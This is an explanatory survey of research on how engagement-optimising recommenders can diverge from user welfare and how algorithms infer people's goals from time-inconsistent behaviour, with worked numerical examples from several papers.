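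The session has two phases. In the first, System 2 wants to continue, so the user stays whichever system is in control. The probability that this phase includes at least n items is qⁿ⁻¹, so its expected length is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, System 2 has had enough, and the user stays only as long as each item appeals to System 1. The expected number of extra items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p), and each costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives:

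expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero. With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

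If a platform raised p in small steps, sessions would grow from two items to six, and each step would look like an improvement. After a further increase, the user would stop using the platform altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and compare it to when some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts. They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

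The sudden exit depends on System 2's foresight. A naive System 2 that ignored System 1 would visit whenever v was above W. At p = 0.9 it would consume 11 items per session for a utility of −5, and the platform would see no departure to warn it. The exit also depends on how people tire of a feed. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse a variant in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and session length rises, falls and rises again as p increases, instead of collapsing once.

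### Two feeds with five-item sessions

Suppose the platform starts with two-item sessions (p = 0, q = 0.5) and changes its ranking, and sessions grow to five items. Two quite different changes could have caused this:

| | Long-span feed | Moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| Span q | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness p | 0 | 0.75 |
| Items the user wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Items the user did not want | 0 | 3 |
| Utility | 10 | 1 |

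A platform that sees only average session length can't tell these feeds apart. The variation in session lengths would help with this pair, but not with every pair. Session length is the sum of two independent waiting times (minus one), one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping q and p leaves the whole distribution unchanged. For example, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.6 gives a utility of 8.5, and one with those values swapped gives a utility of 1, but sessions average 6.5 items on both.

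These utilities count only System 2's interests. If System 1's enjoyment also counted, and each extra item gave it a pleasure of 1, that pleasure would offset the value of the lost time. The moreish feed would then be worth 4 instead of 1, and raising p would do no harm. Other writers dispute leaving System 1 out.

### When longer sessions are good for the user

A platform controls p, q and v only indirectly, by adjusting features it can see, such as the mix of topics. Each setting of these features corresponds to some combination of p, q and v that the platform can't see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can produce its content manifold. Whether engagement is a good guide depends on the shape of this set.

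If the platform can only improve quality, raising q and v together while p stays at zero, longer sessions always mean happier users. But a change often affects p and v together, since content that appeals more to System 1 may also be more enjoyable for System 2. Suppose that v = 3 + 2p, with W = 1 and q = 0.5 as before. Utility then rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, where sessions average three items. Beyond that point it falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.88, where sessions average 9.5 items. A platform that maximised session length would therefore raise p beyond the value that is best for users. Even the best feed includes one unwanted item per session on average, so removing all moreishness would also make users worse off.

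Platforms can also mix sources. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a random mixture has the weighted average of its sources' parameters. If half the items come from a source with p = 0 and half from one with p = 0.8, the feed has p = 0.4 and a utility of about 3.3 (with v = 3 and q = 0.5). That is well above 2, the average of the sources' separate utilities of 4 and 0, because moreishness reduces utility most when p is already high.

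A general theorem covers every manifold. If the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, then at least one of two things is true of it:

- It is more moreish than the best feed.
- It has a longer span than the best feed and a lower value per item.

The second possibility doesn't depend on System 1. Suppose a single clear instructional video is worth 10 and the user is finished after watching it. With W = 1, that session has one item and a utility of 9. The platform would instead choose a padded series with v = 2 and q = 0.8, which has five-item sessions and a utility of 5.

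Another theorem gives conditions under which maximising engagement nearly succeeds. Suppose that no available content has a moreishness above α and that every value is within β of some v₀. Then the user loses at most

2β × (session length at the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

The loss is at most about 1.2 if the best feed is the long-span one above (five items, with a utility of 10) and α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and v₀ = 3. This is the salad case, but a platform can't check from its logs whether it is in that case, because the conditions depend on p and v, which the logs don't reveal.

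The model also leaves out habit formation and addiction, which *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) studies in short videos. Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p, q or v for any real feed, so their results show how rising engagement could hurt users, but finding out how often it does requires measurements.

### Telling chips from salad with a little extra data

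Platforms have enormous behavioural logs but few survey answers, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, and then relying on engagement only where it is a good guide to what users want.

One method is to ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. On the long-span feed above, every item is worth a net 2, so a ten-item session has a utility of 20. On the moreish feed, average utility is about 2.2 after two or three items, close to zero after eight and −1.5 after ten. A long session there usually means that System 1 took over. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction rises with length if q is larger than p and falls if p is larger than q. The method works only if people's answers reflect System 2's view.

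A platform could also ask people how long they want to spend. In the model, they want 1/(1 − q) items and consume p/(1 − p) more, so the platform can calculate p from the difference. Someone who wants two items and watches five has a p of 0.75. Minimising this difference would be a poor goal because the difference is also zero for anyone who never visits.

The number of visitors is also informative, because people have different outside options. With v = 3 and q = 0.5, anyone whose W is below 3 would visit a feed with no moreishness. At p = 0.75, only those with a W below 1.2 would. The remaining visitors would stay longer, so a platform that looked only at average session length per visitor would see an improvement while its audience shrank. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, mention later work that uses the probability of a return visit as a sign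 of long-term satisfaction.

Changes to the interface can help show which content is moreish. A suggested break makes little difference to someone who still wants to watch, but if only System 1 was keeping the user there, it gives System 2 a chance to end the session. If many users left straight after breaks, that would therefore suggest the content was moreish. Similarly, if autoplay increased viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip would probably be more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to assume how a break or autoplay affects p, q and v, because the data alone can't show this.

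### Showing several options

Many platforms offer a set of thumbnails instead of a single next item. In an extension of the model, the user looks through d previews in random order. Each appeals to System 1 with probability p, and the user takes the first one that does. If none does, the user follows System 2 and either picks the most valuable option or leaves.

More options give System 2 a better choice, but make System 1 more likely to take control. With p = 0.1, System 1 takes control 10 percent of the time with one preview, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user.

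They also construct a case in which adding a second option makes the user better off but lowers engagement. The user wants exactly one item (q = 0), W is 1, p is 0.01, and each item is worth either 1.011 or 1.05 with equal probability. With one option, the user always takes it and consumes 1.01 items on average, for a utility of about 0.020. With two options, starting a session carries a greater risk of being drawn in, so System 2 leaves if both items are worth only 1.011. Utility rises to about 0.022, while average consumption falls to 0.77 items. A platform that compared the two designs by engagement would keep the single option. The gain is tiny, but the example shows that no simple rule such as "offer fewer options than would maximize engagement" is always right.

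Anwar and colleagues study which item people choose instead of how long they stay. In their model each option has an enrichment, meaning what the user really wants from it, and a temptation. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The options include something off the platform, which turns out to matter a great deal. In the following example with invented numbers, the weights are equal:

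| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Comedy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Off the platform: scrolling in another app | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Off the platform: revising for an exam | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

If the user would otherwise be scrolling, recommending the comedy gives them an enrichment of 6, while recommending only the documentary leaves them scrolling, with an enrichment of 1. But if they would otherwise be revising, which has an enrichment of 9, the platform should recommend the documentary or nothing, because the comedy would draw them away from their work.

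Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knew all these scores, and how likely each outside alternative was, would do best by recommending whichever item gave the highest expected enrichment in that round. No platform knows them, so the researchers propose a way to estimate them that assumes people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it.

### Users who try to steer the algorithm

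Some people try to train their feeds by skipping things they would rather not see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, by Ali Shirali, examines how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile.

The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other makes its best response. The users lead, with each type of user committing to a rule for how often to accept each kind of item. The algorithm then chooses recommendations to maximise total engagement, and updates its belief about the user's type after every acceptance or refusal. In this model, System 2 controls whether the user accepts an item, and System 1 controls how long each engagement lasts.

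In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer's songs keep people listening for ten tracks and calm music for five. This listener gets a reward of 8 from accepting the singer and 10 from accepting calm music. Many other listeners prefer the singer and never refuse, so the service plays the singer by default.

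The listener can accept the singer every time, for a reward of 8 per recommendation. Or they can refuse once and get nothing that time. The refusal tells the service that this is not one of the singer's devotees, so it plays calm music from then on. If the listener discounts by a factor γ per recommendation, the totals are:

always accept: 8/(1 − γ)

refuse once: 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations the listener looks ahead, so refusing is better if the horizon is above 5. In general, for a tempting item a with reward r(a) and a more rewarding item b with reward r(b), the critical horizon is r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)), which Shirali calls the burden of alignment.

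The closer the two rewards are, the longer the horizon the listener needs. If the singer were worth 9, the listener would need a horizon above 10, and if the singer were worth 5, a horizon above 2 would be enough. In the original example, a listener whose horizon is too short accepts the singer every time and gets a total reward of 800 over 100 recommendations, while refusing once would give 990. The shortsighted listener discounts exponentially, so their ranking of the two strategies never reverses. The inconsistency lies in System 1's control over listening time, which makes the less rewarding music more profitable for the service.

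When these listeners make up a large enough share of users, their commitment to refuse the singer is enough to make calm music the default, so nobody actually has to refuse anything. The burden of refusing falls only on people with minority tastes.

Now suppose the service adds a small "not for me" button, and pressing it costs the listener 1 in effort. The listener can press it and still accept the singer some of the time. They must accept less than half the time, since the singer brings the service ten tracks per acceptance and calm music brings five. Above one half, the service would gain more by playing the singer even if it knew exactly who was listening. In the first round the listener now gets almost 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of nothing, followed by calm music. The critical γ falls to 5/7, and the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. In general it is

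[r(b) − (ρ × r(a) − c)] / [r(b) − r(a)]

where c is the cost of the signal and ρ is the engagement length of b divided by that of a (here one half). The button helps because it separates sending a message from giving up a reward. The cost itself does not help. A cheaper button shortens the horizon further, to about 3 as the cost approaches zero.

Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mainly offers affirmation may keep someone talking longer while delaying their progress. The person chooses whether to use the chatbot in that mode, but System 1 determines how long each conversation lasts.

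All of this assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the algorithm has full information about the strategy of every type of user. Shirali supports the idea that users act strategically by citing laboratory and online experiments in which people changed their behaviour to shape later recommendations. The most important assumption is that System 2 controls every acceptance. In Kleinberg and colleagues' main model, an appealing item leaves the user no chance to refuse the next one, so even a very farsighted user could not steer the feed in this way.

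### Popular and niche items: a gap without inner conflict

Engagement and utility can diverge even for people who have a single set of preferences and always pick the best available option. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a platform that recommends two items at every visit. The user takes the better one, or neither if they prefer to leave. Engagement is the number of visits on which the user takes something.

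Suppose each item is either popular or niche. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone, and leaving is worth 0. One user in a hundred is an enthusiast who values niche items at 99, and everyone else values them at −1, so the average value of a niche item is 0. Each user's values vary randomly around these numbers, so people occasionally take an item of the kind they usually dislike.

In the model, people offered two popular items take one on about 84 percent of visits. Replacing one of those items with a niche item lowers that rate to about 76 percent for ordinary users and raises it to nearly 100 percent for enthusiasts. The platform can't tell who the enthusiasts are until it shows people a niche item. Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show a niche item to anyone.

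For utility, the experiment is well worth making. Each enthusiast gains almost 100 per visit. Averaged over all users that is about 1 per visit, compared with about 1.86 from popular items alone. Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that begins with one item of each kind and returns to popular items once the user's choices make enthusiasm less likely than it seemed at the start. When enthusiasts are very rare, one rejection of the niche item is enough, so the trial lasts only about 1.1 visits for a typical user. The table compares this policy with always showing popular items, as the share of enthusiasts approaches zero:

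| Weight the platform gives each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The gap arises because a click counts the same whether the item is worth 1 or 99. In this model, people's choices correctly reveal which option they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it. The platform can therefore find the better feed by varying its recommendations more, without measuring utility. This would not work for the late-night viewer, who could choose just as impulsively from a more varied menu.

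The size of the gain depends on adding up utility across people, since nearly all of the gain goes to a tiny group whose enjoyment is enormous. Besbes and colleagues also simulated other distributions of taste, which the platform did not know in advance. A similar gap appeared when few users liked niche items, but not for every distribution. They leave inconsistent preferences to future work.

An experiment at Netflix provides a check on the prediction that recommenders that learn from engagement end up recommending only popular items. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from about 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The researchers all worked at Netflix at the time. One group of subscribers kept a frozen version of the recommender system, while the other received every update Netflix released. The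 system optimises signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which Netflix uses as proxies for whether people will keep subscribing.

The updates to Netflix's engagement-driven system moved both recommendations and plays away from the most popular 5 percent of titles, mainly towards others in the more popular half of the catalogue. The less popular half hardly gained. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent, and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2 percent. Aridor and colleagues suggest that moderately popular titles have enough viewers for the system to learn who likes them, whereas obscure ones generate too little data. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, finding an obscure title's few enthusiasts adds almost nothing to engagement, which could also explain why those titles hardly gained. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

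The study also compares two versions of a system that learns from engagement, and no group received recommendations aimed at anything other than engagement. Subscribers in the updated group gave 0.57 percent more positive ratings in total, but they rated a slightly smaller share of their plays positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were marginal titles that subscribers would not otherwise have started. Nobody asked subscribers the next day whether they were glad they had watched more.

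## Algorithms that infer goals by modelling the bias, and how they were tested

Researchers can ask people whether they were glad they watched more, or they can assume that people have a specific bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, and look for the goals that would lead someone with that bias to behave as they did. The proofs about behaviour alone show that an algorithm needs some assumption of this sort. Researchers have built several algorithms that use the second approach and have tested most of them on simulated people, because they can choose a simulated person's goals and then check whether the algorithm recovers them.

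### A donut store on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues use a small map on which a person walks, one square at a time, to a place to eat. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start than D2, and the shortest route to the cafe goes past D2. Alice sets off along that route but turns into D2 and eats donuts. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the cafe.

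Alice's walk makes no sense for a consistent person who knows the area. If she preferred donuts she would have gone to D1, and if she preferred the cafe she would have walked on. But it does make sense for a naive hyperbolic discounter. Suppose that k = 1, donuts are worth 10 and the cafe is worth 24. D1 is three moves from the start, D2 is four and the cafe is six. (These numbers are invented, and Evans and colleagues give each place both an immediate and a delayed utility.)

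| Where Alice is | Best donut option | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 (D1) | 24/7 ≈ 3.4 |
| One move before D2 | 10/2 = 5 (D2) | 24/4 = 6 |
| At the door of D2 | 10 (D2) | 24/3 = 8 |

Beth foresees that she would give in at the door of D2, so she rules out the short route. If the longer route takes eight moves, the cafe is worth 24/9, or about 2.7, which is still more than the 2.5 she would get from D1.

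Both agents choose by softmax. The expected utility of taking action a in place s is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where d is the delay before the person takes the action, and s′ and a′ are the next place and the next action. When the person is actually choosing, d is 0. To work out the second term, they have to predict a′, and this is the only point at which the two types differ. A naive person predicts the action they would choose at delay d + 1, which amounts to assuming that their later self will share today's ranking. A sophisticated person predicts the action they would choose at delay 0, with the donuts right in front of them. Both still discount the outcome by its delay from the present.

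The algorithm uses an observed walk to infer five unknowns: the person's utilities, their beliefs (such as whether the noodle shop is open), their type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), the discount parameter k and the amount of noise. It starts with equal probabilities across a limited range of each unknown. It then calculates how probable the walk would be under each combination and uses Bayes' rule to update all five together. Because it considers only these kinds of people, it excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations from the start.

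The algorithm infers that Alice is either naive or making very noisy choices. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than donuts, but not too much more. In the example above, her walk implies that the cafe is worth between 17.5 and 30. This range depends on k (with k = 0.5 it would be 16 to 20), so the algorithm has to infer utilities and discounting together.

Evans and colleagues also give the algorithm three episodes in which the same person eats donuts twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. It assigns a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) to a preference for the cafe, and this probability is higher if the prior makes high noise less likely. An algorithm that doesn't model time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

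### What human judges made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations, so they compared the algorithm's inferences with people's.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. But the design made these explanations easy to accept, because the subjects had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe, they knew that the walker had accurate information, and temptation was one of the four explanations they were given.

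In the second experiment, which removed all this help, 31 people explained a version of Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained a version of Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". In each case, the algorithm favoured the same three explanations as people did. It also rated temptation below the others, because temptation fits these walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

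In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals and one cafe meal, and 54 percent (plus or minus 7) inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the interval includes 50 percent, so the result does not show that most people would make this inference. The interval may also be too narrow, since the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14 points either way. The result is still evidence against the idea that people simply count choices, because about half of them inferred a preference for the place with fewer visits.

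Human judges can show whether an algorithm interprets behaviour in a way that people find natural, but not whether the interpretation is correct, because Alice is fictional and there is no fact about what she wanted. If people tend to see temptation where there is none, an algorithm that made the same mistake would score well. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

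### Nine days of putting off a paper

Procrastination is a simple case where the assumption about bias changes the inferred preferences. Suppose a writer has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Doing the work lowers the writer's utility by 1 on whichever day it is done, and the finished paper later brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A time-consistent person would write the paper on the first day if it seemed worth the effort and otherwise never write it, but this writer does it on the ninth day.

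In a simulation, researchers used two algorithms to infer R from the writer's record. The first modelled the writer as consistent apart from softmax noise. After the writer had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the writer did not care enough about the paper to do the work. The second algorithm also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, and it never assigned this a high probability. When the writer finished on the last day, the first algorithm's estimate of R returned almost to its starting point, because its model could explain the whole record only with a great deal of noise.

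Someone can care about the paper and still wait this long. Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives a day after the work, and k is 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. A naive writer therefore waits every day, expecting to work the next day. On the ninth day, waiting would mean getting nothing, so they write the paper. An assistant that used the first algorithm might stop sending reminders after day six, when this writer still needed them.

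The second algorithm's advantage is that it rules out fewer explanations. The simulation does not show that the algorithm can detect procrastination in general, because the daily cost is fixed and given to the algorithm. If costs varied in an unknown way, Heidhues and Strack's theorem would apply, and a time-consistent person could also have produced the same delay.

### A dieter with two systems

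*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, a 2019 conference paper, models the conflict with two sets of rewards. For a dieter, the System 1 reward is 1 for a donut and 0 for a kale smoothie, while the System 2 reward is −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. System 2 makes the choice, but a penalty is subtracted from its reward when it overrules System 1, equal to ψ times the reward System 1 loses. The kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the dieter takes the kale if ψ is below 2.

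System 1 also discounts the future more steeply. If both snacks are one step away, the threshold rises from 2 to 2γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two systems' discount factors. The paper's main experiment uses γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5. With these values, the threshold is 3.3 at one step and about 5.4 at two, so the dieter would eat a donut that was at hand but choose kale if both snacks were at least two steps away.

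In the experiment, a simulated dieter walks around a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie. From the far corner, the dieter goes around the donut to reach the smoothie, but from squares next to the donut, the dieter eats it. Ordinary IRL, which assumes a single consistent set of rewards, inferred that the dieter liked donuts, although it was given 50 simulated walks from every starting square and the true discount rates. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking five more steps would make the smoothie worth only about 5 percent less, so a consistent person who takes the nearby donut must like it almost as much.

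If an assistant relied on this estimate and could bring either a donut or nothing, it would bring the donut, which is worse than bringing nothing according to System 2's rewards. The paper draws this conclusion from the inferred rewards and does not simulate an assistant that acts on them.

The corrected algorithm looks for a set of rewards for each system by calculating how probable the walks would be if System 2 had to give up some reward to overrule System 1. With the right version of this rule, it inferred that only System 1 liked donuts. An assistant could then leave the donut behind, or offer to order the kale in advance. This recommendation also depends on treating System 2's rewards as the person's true goals, which the paper assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues do.

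### Return visits as a sign of utility

On a real feed, an algorithm can't see what the user was heading for, so Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that System 2 decides whether to visit a platform. In Agarwal and Usunier's model, either system can bring a user back, but an impulsive pull fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

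The model is a self-exciting point process (also called a Hawkes process), in which each visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits:

visit rate = μ + the sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is a base rate and s is the time since the past visit. The numbers α₁ and α₂ give the expected number of further visits that a session directly triggers through impulse and through utility. They depend on what the session contained. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, and the model assumes that β₁ is larger. The table uses the rates from the researchers' simulations (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1), with α₁ and α₂ both set to 0.5:

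| Time since the session | Added rate from impulse | Added rate from utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

Both effects bring half an extra visit on average, but visits from the impulsive one nearly always come within the first unit of time. Over many sessions, an algorithm can therefore learn which content leads to quick returns and which leads to later ones. Agarwal and colleagues represent each item by a known list of features and give each user two unknown lists of weights, one for moreishness and one for utility. They prove that with enough data, maximum likelihood estimation recovers both lists. The proof works because a sum of two exponential curves with different rates can be split into its parts in only one way.

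The theorem requires that sessions vary enough to cover every feature and that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. The second condition is demanding because most feeds change what they show in response to how people use them.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data from their own model, with one simulated user and 1,000 items. The estimates improved with more data but were very poor when the two effects faded equally fast. The test of fading speeds used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data, so a platform would probably have to pool data from similar users, as the researchers suggest. Ranking items by estimated utility gave the simulated user the highest possible utility. Ranking them by engagement, which the researchers defined as the sum of moreishness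 and utility, lost almost half of that utility when the two were even slightly opposed. These results show that the method works if the model is true, but they don't provide evidence that real users behave like the model.

Habit could also produce returns. A habit of opening the app with morning coffee, whatever it showed the day before, mostly raises the base rate μ, which does little harm to the estimates. But if moreish sessions gradually build a habit that keeps people coming back for weeks, the effect of those sessions fades slowly and the algorithm will count it as utility. The theorem only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and interpreting the slow one as utility is an assumption.

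Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction and that their model has not yet been tested in a real-world setting. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right. Return visits can also understate usefulness, since a video that shows someone how to fix a leaking tap for good may be very useful and give them no reason to return.

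### Inferring the discounting when the goals are known

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) develops a method to try to infer how a person discounts rewards in a laboratory, where researchers can set the rewards themselves. It starts from an argument that hyperbolic discounting can be rational when a promised reward might disappear at any moment. If the risk is constant and known, the chance that the reward is still there falls exponentially with time. If the risk is constant but unknown, the person should average that chance over the possible risks, and for a standard choice of prior beliefs the average falls hyperbolically. The longer the reward survives, the lower the risk probably is, so the person should become more patient.

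Such a person carries out their original plans. In the earlier choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 on day 31 (with k = 1), they would plan to wait. If nothing has gone wrong by day 30, the 110 dollars are worth 110 × 31/32, or about 107, so they do wait. They behave like the resolute agent of Skalse and Abate, unlike the late-night viewer, who abandons the plan. A hyperbolic curve in someone's early choices therefore does not by itself show that they need help with temptation.

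The method uses the times at which a person switches from one action to another, such as from spending income to investing it. At each switch, the two actions must be equally good, so the algorithm looks for discount parameters that make them equal. Schultheis and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, one about investment and one about moving along a line towards a nearer or a more distant reward. In both, the best-fitting parameters were close to the true ones. The researchers planned to use the method in experiments with people.

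Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, try to infer utilities and discounting together, for use by automated investment advisers. They prove that, under certain conditions, both can be inferred from a client's investment and spending decisions, even if the discounting is not exponential. But their learning algorithm assumes exponential discounting, so it can estimate how patient a client is but cannot detect present bias. They tested it on two numerical examples.

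### When biased behaviour is more informative

Alice's detour into the donut store put both a lower and an upper limit on how much she valued the cafe. A consistent person's walk straight to the cafe would have shown only that they preferred it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found many cases where biased choices reveal more about preferences than consistent ones. On one of their maps, a far-sighted walker always goes around a hole to reach a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted walker takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their route shows which value it has.

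Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of bias in small random environments and gave the algorithm the correct model of each bias. With enough data, seven of the eight made an agent's rewards easier to infer than a perfectly rational agent's, at least at some strength of the bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

The same was true in a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their goals, so the algorithm learned almost nothing from them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved in two distinct ways, which gave the algorithm about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Those who cared most about speed drove off the road to overtake.

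This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that misleading alternative rewards nearly always exist. But in the random environments, Chan and colleagues' algorithm chose among only 64 possible reward functions, so most of the theorem's alternatives were not on the list. The simulations are also stronger evidence about short-sightedness than about abandoned plans, because their formula for hyperbolic discounting makes the discount depend on the size of the future value instead of its delay. Schultheis and colleagues point out that formulas of this type can't reproduce a given discount function.

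### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to copy how simulated demonstrators turn rewards into actions, and then used the network to work back from actions to rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still had to assume something, and they tried two assumptions. In one version, they gave the algorithm the true rewards on 7,000 maps and had it infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started the network out as a nearly optimal planner.

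They scored each algorithm by planning as well as possible with the rewards it inferred, then measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that this achieved. The table gives some of the results. The last column gives results with the network replaced by an almost exact planning calculation that assumes an optimal demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Network, learns bias from known rewards | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
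|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 98 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86 | 74 | 91 | 96 |
| Naive hyperbolic with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 48 |
| Average of all twelve types | 67 | 80 | 90 | 72 |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming either standard model. The version without known rewards also did better, scoring about 86 percent. When Shah and colleagues removed its nearly optimal starting point, its score fell to around zero, much as expected from the theorem.

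They nevertheless judged that replacing the exact planner with a network did more harm than learning the bias did good. For an optimal demonstrator, the replacement lowered the score from 98 to about 87 percent. But the balance seems to depend on the demonstrator. In their own results for naive hyperbolic discounters with random noise, the learned network scored twice as high as the exact planner with the wrong assumption.

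Without noise, even the exact planner that assumed optimality scored 96 percent for naive hyperbolic discounters. Shah and colleagues suggest that such algorithms do well when a demonstrator eventually reaches the best location, because reaching it is enough to identify it. If so, these maps are a weak test of the cases that matter most here, in which temptation changes where a person ends up. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but someone who is careful with money may still be impulsive with videos.

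### When the assumed bias is wrong

Chan and colleagues found that when an algorithm treats systematically biased people as merely noisy, its estimates of what they want are sometimes worse than its beliefs before it saw any behaviour. In one of their examples, a walker who looks only four steps ahead takes a small reward because they don't see the larger one further on. An algorithm that assumes noisy (softmax) choice infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

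In many of the simulations, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed softmax. This was also true when the algorithm confused two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount rate and a fixed planning horizon.

But small differences between models sometimes matter. A dieter whose System 1 does not expect System 2 to overrule it later keeps well away from the donut, because every step past it feels like giving it up again. A dieter whose System 1 does expect to be overruled passes one square from the donut. The 2019 paper applied each version of the algorithm to walks by the other kind of dieter. The version that assumed System 1 did not expect to be overruled was wrong about donuts in the same way as ordinary IRL. The version that assumed the opposite still got the order of preferences right.

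An algorithm can also go wrong by assuming present bias when the person has a different bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated how long the work would take, a bias called the planning fallacy. An algorithm that tried to explain the missed deadline by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

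*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred rewards, but the proof uses a contrived case that is unlikely in practice. In its experiments with several simulated biases and actual human behaviour, the inferred rewards consistently became more accurate as the model of the person improved. This is a reason to work on better models, but a designer can't use it to judge how good a particular model already is.

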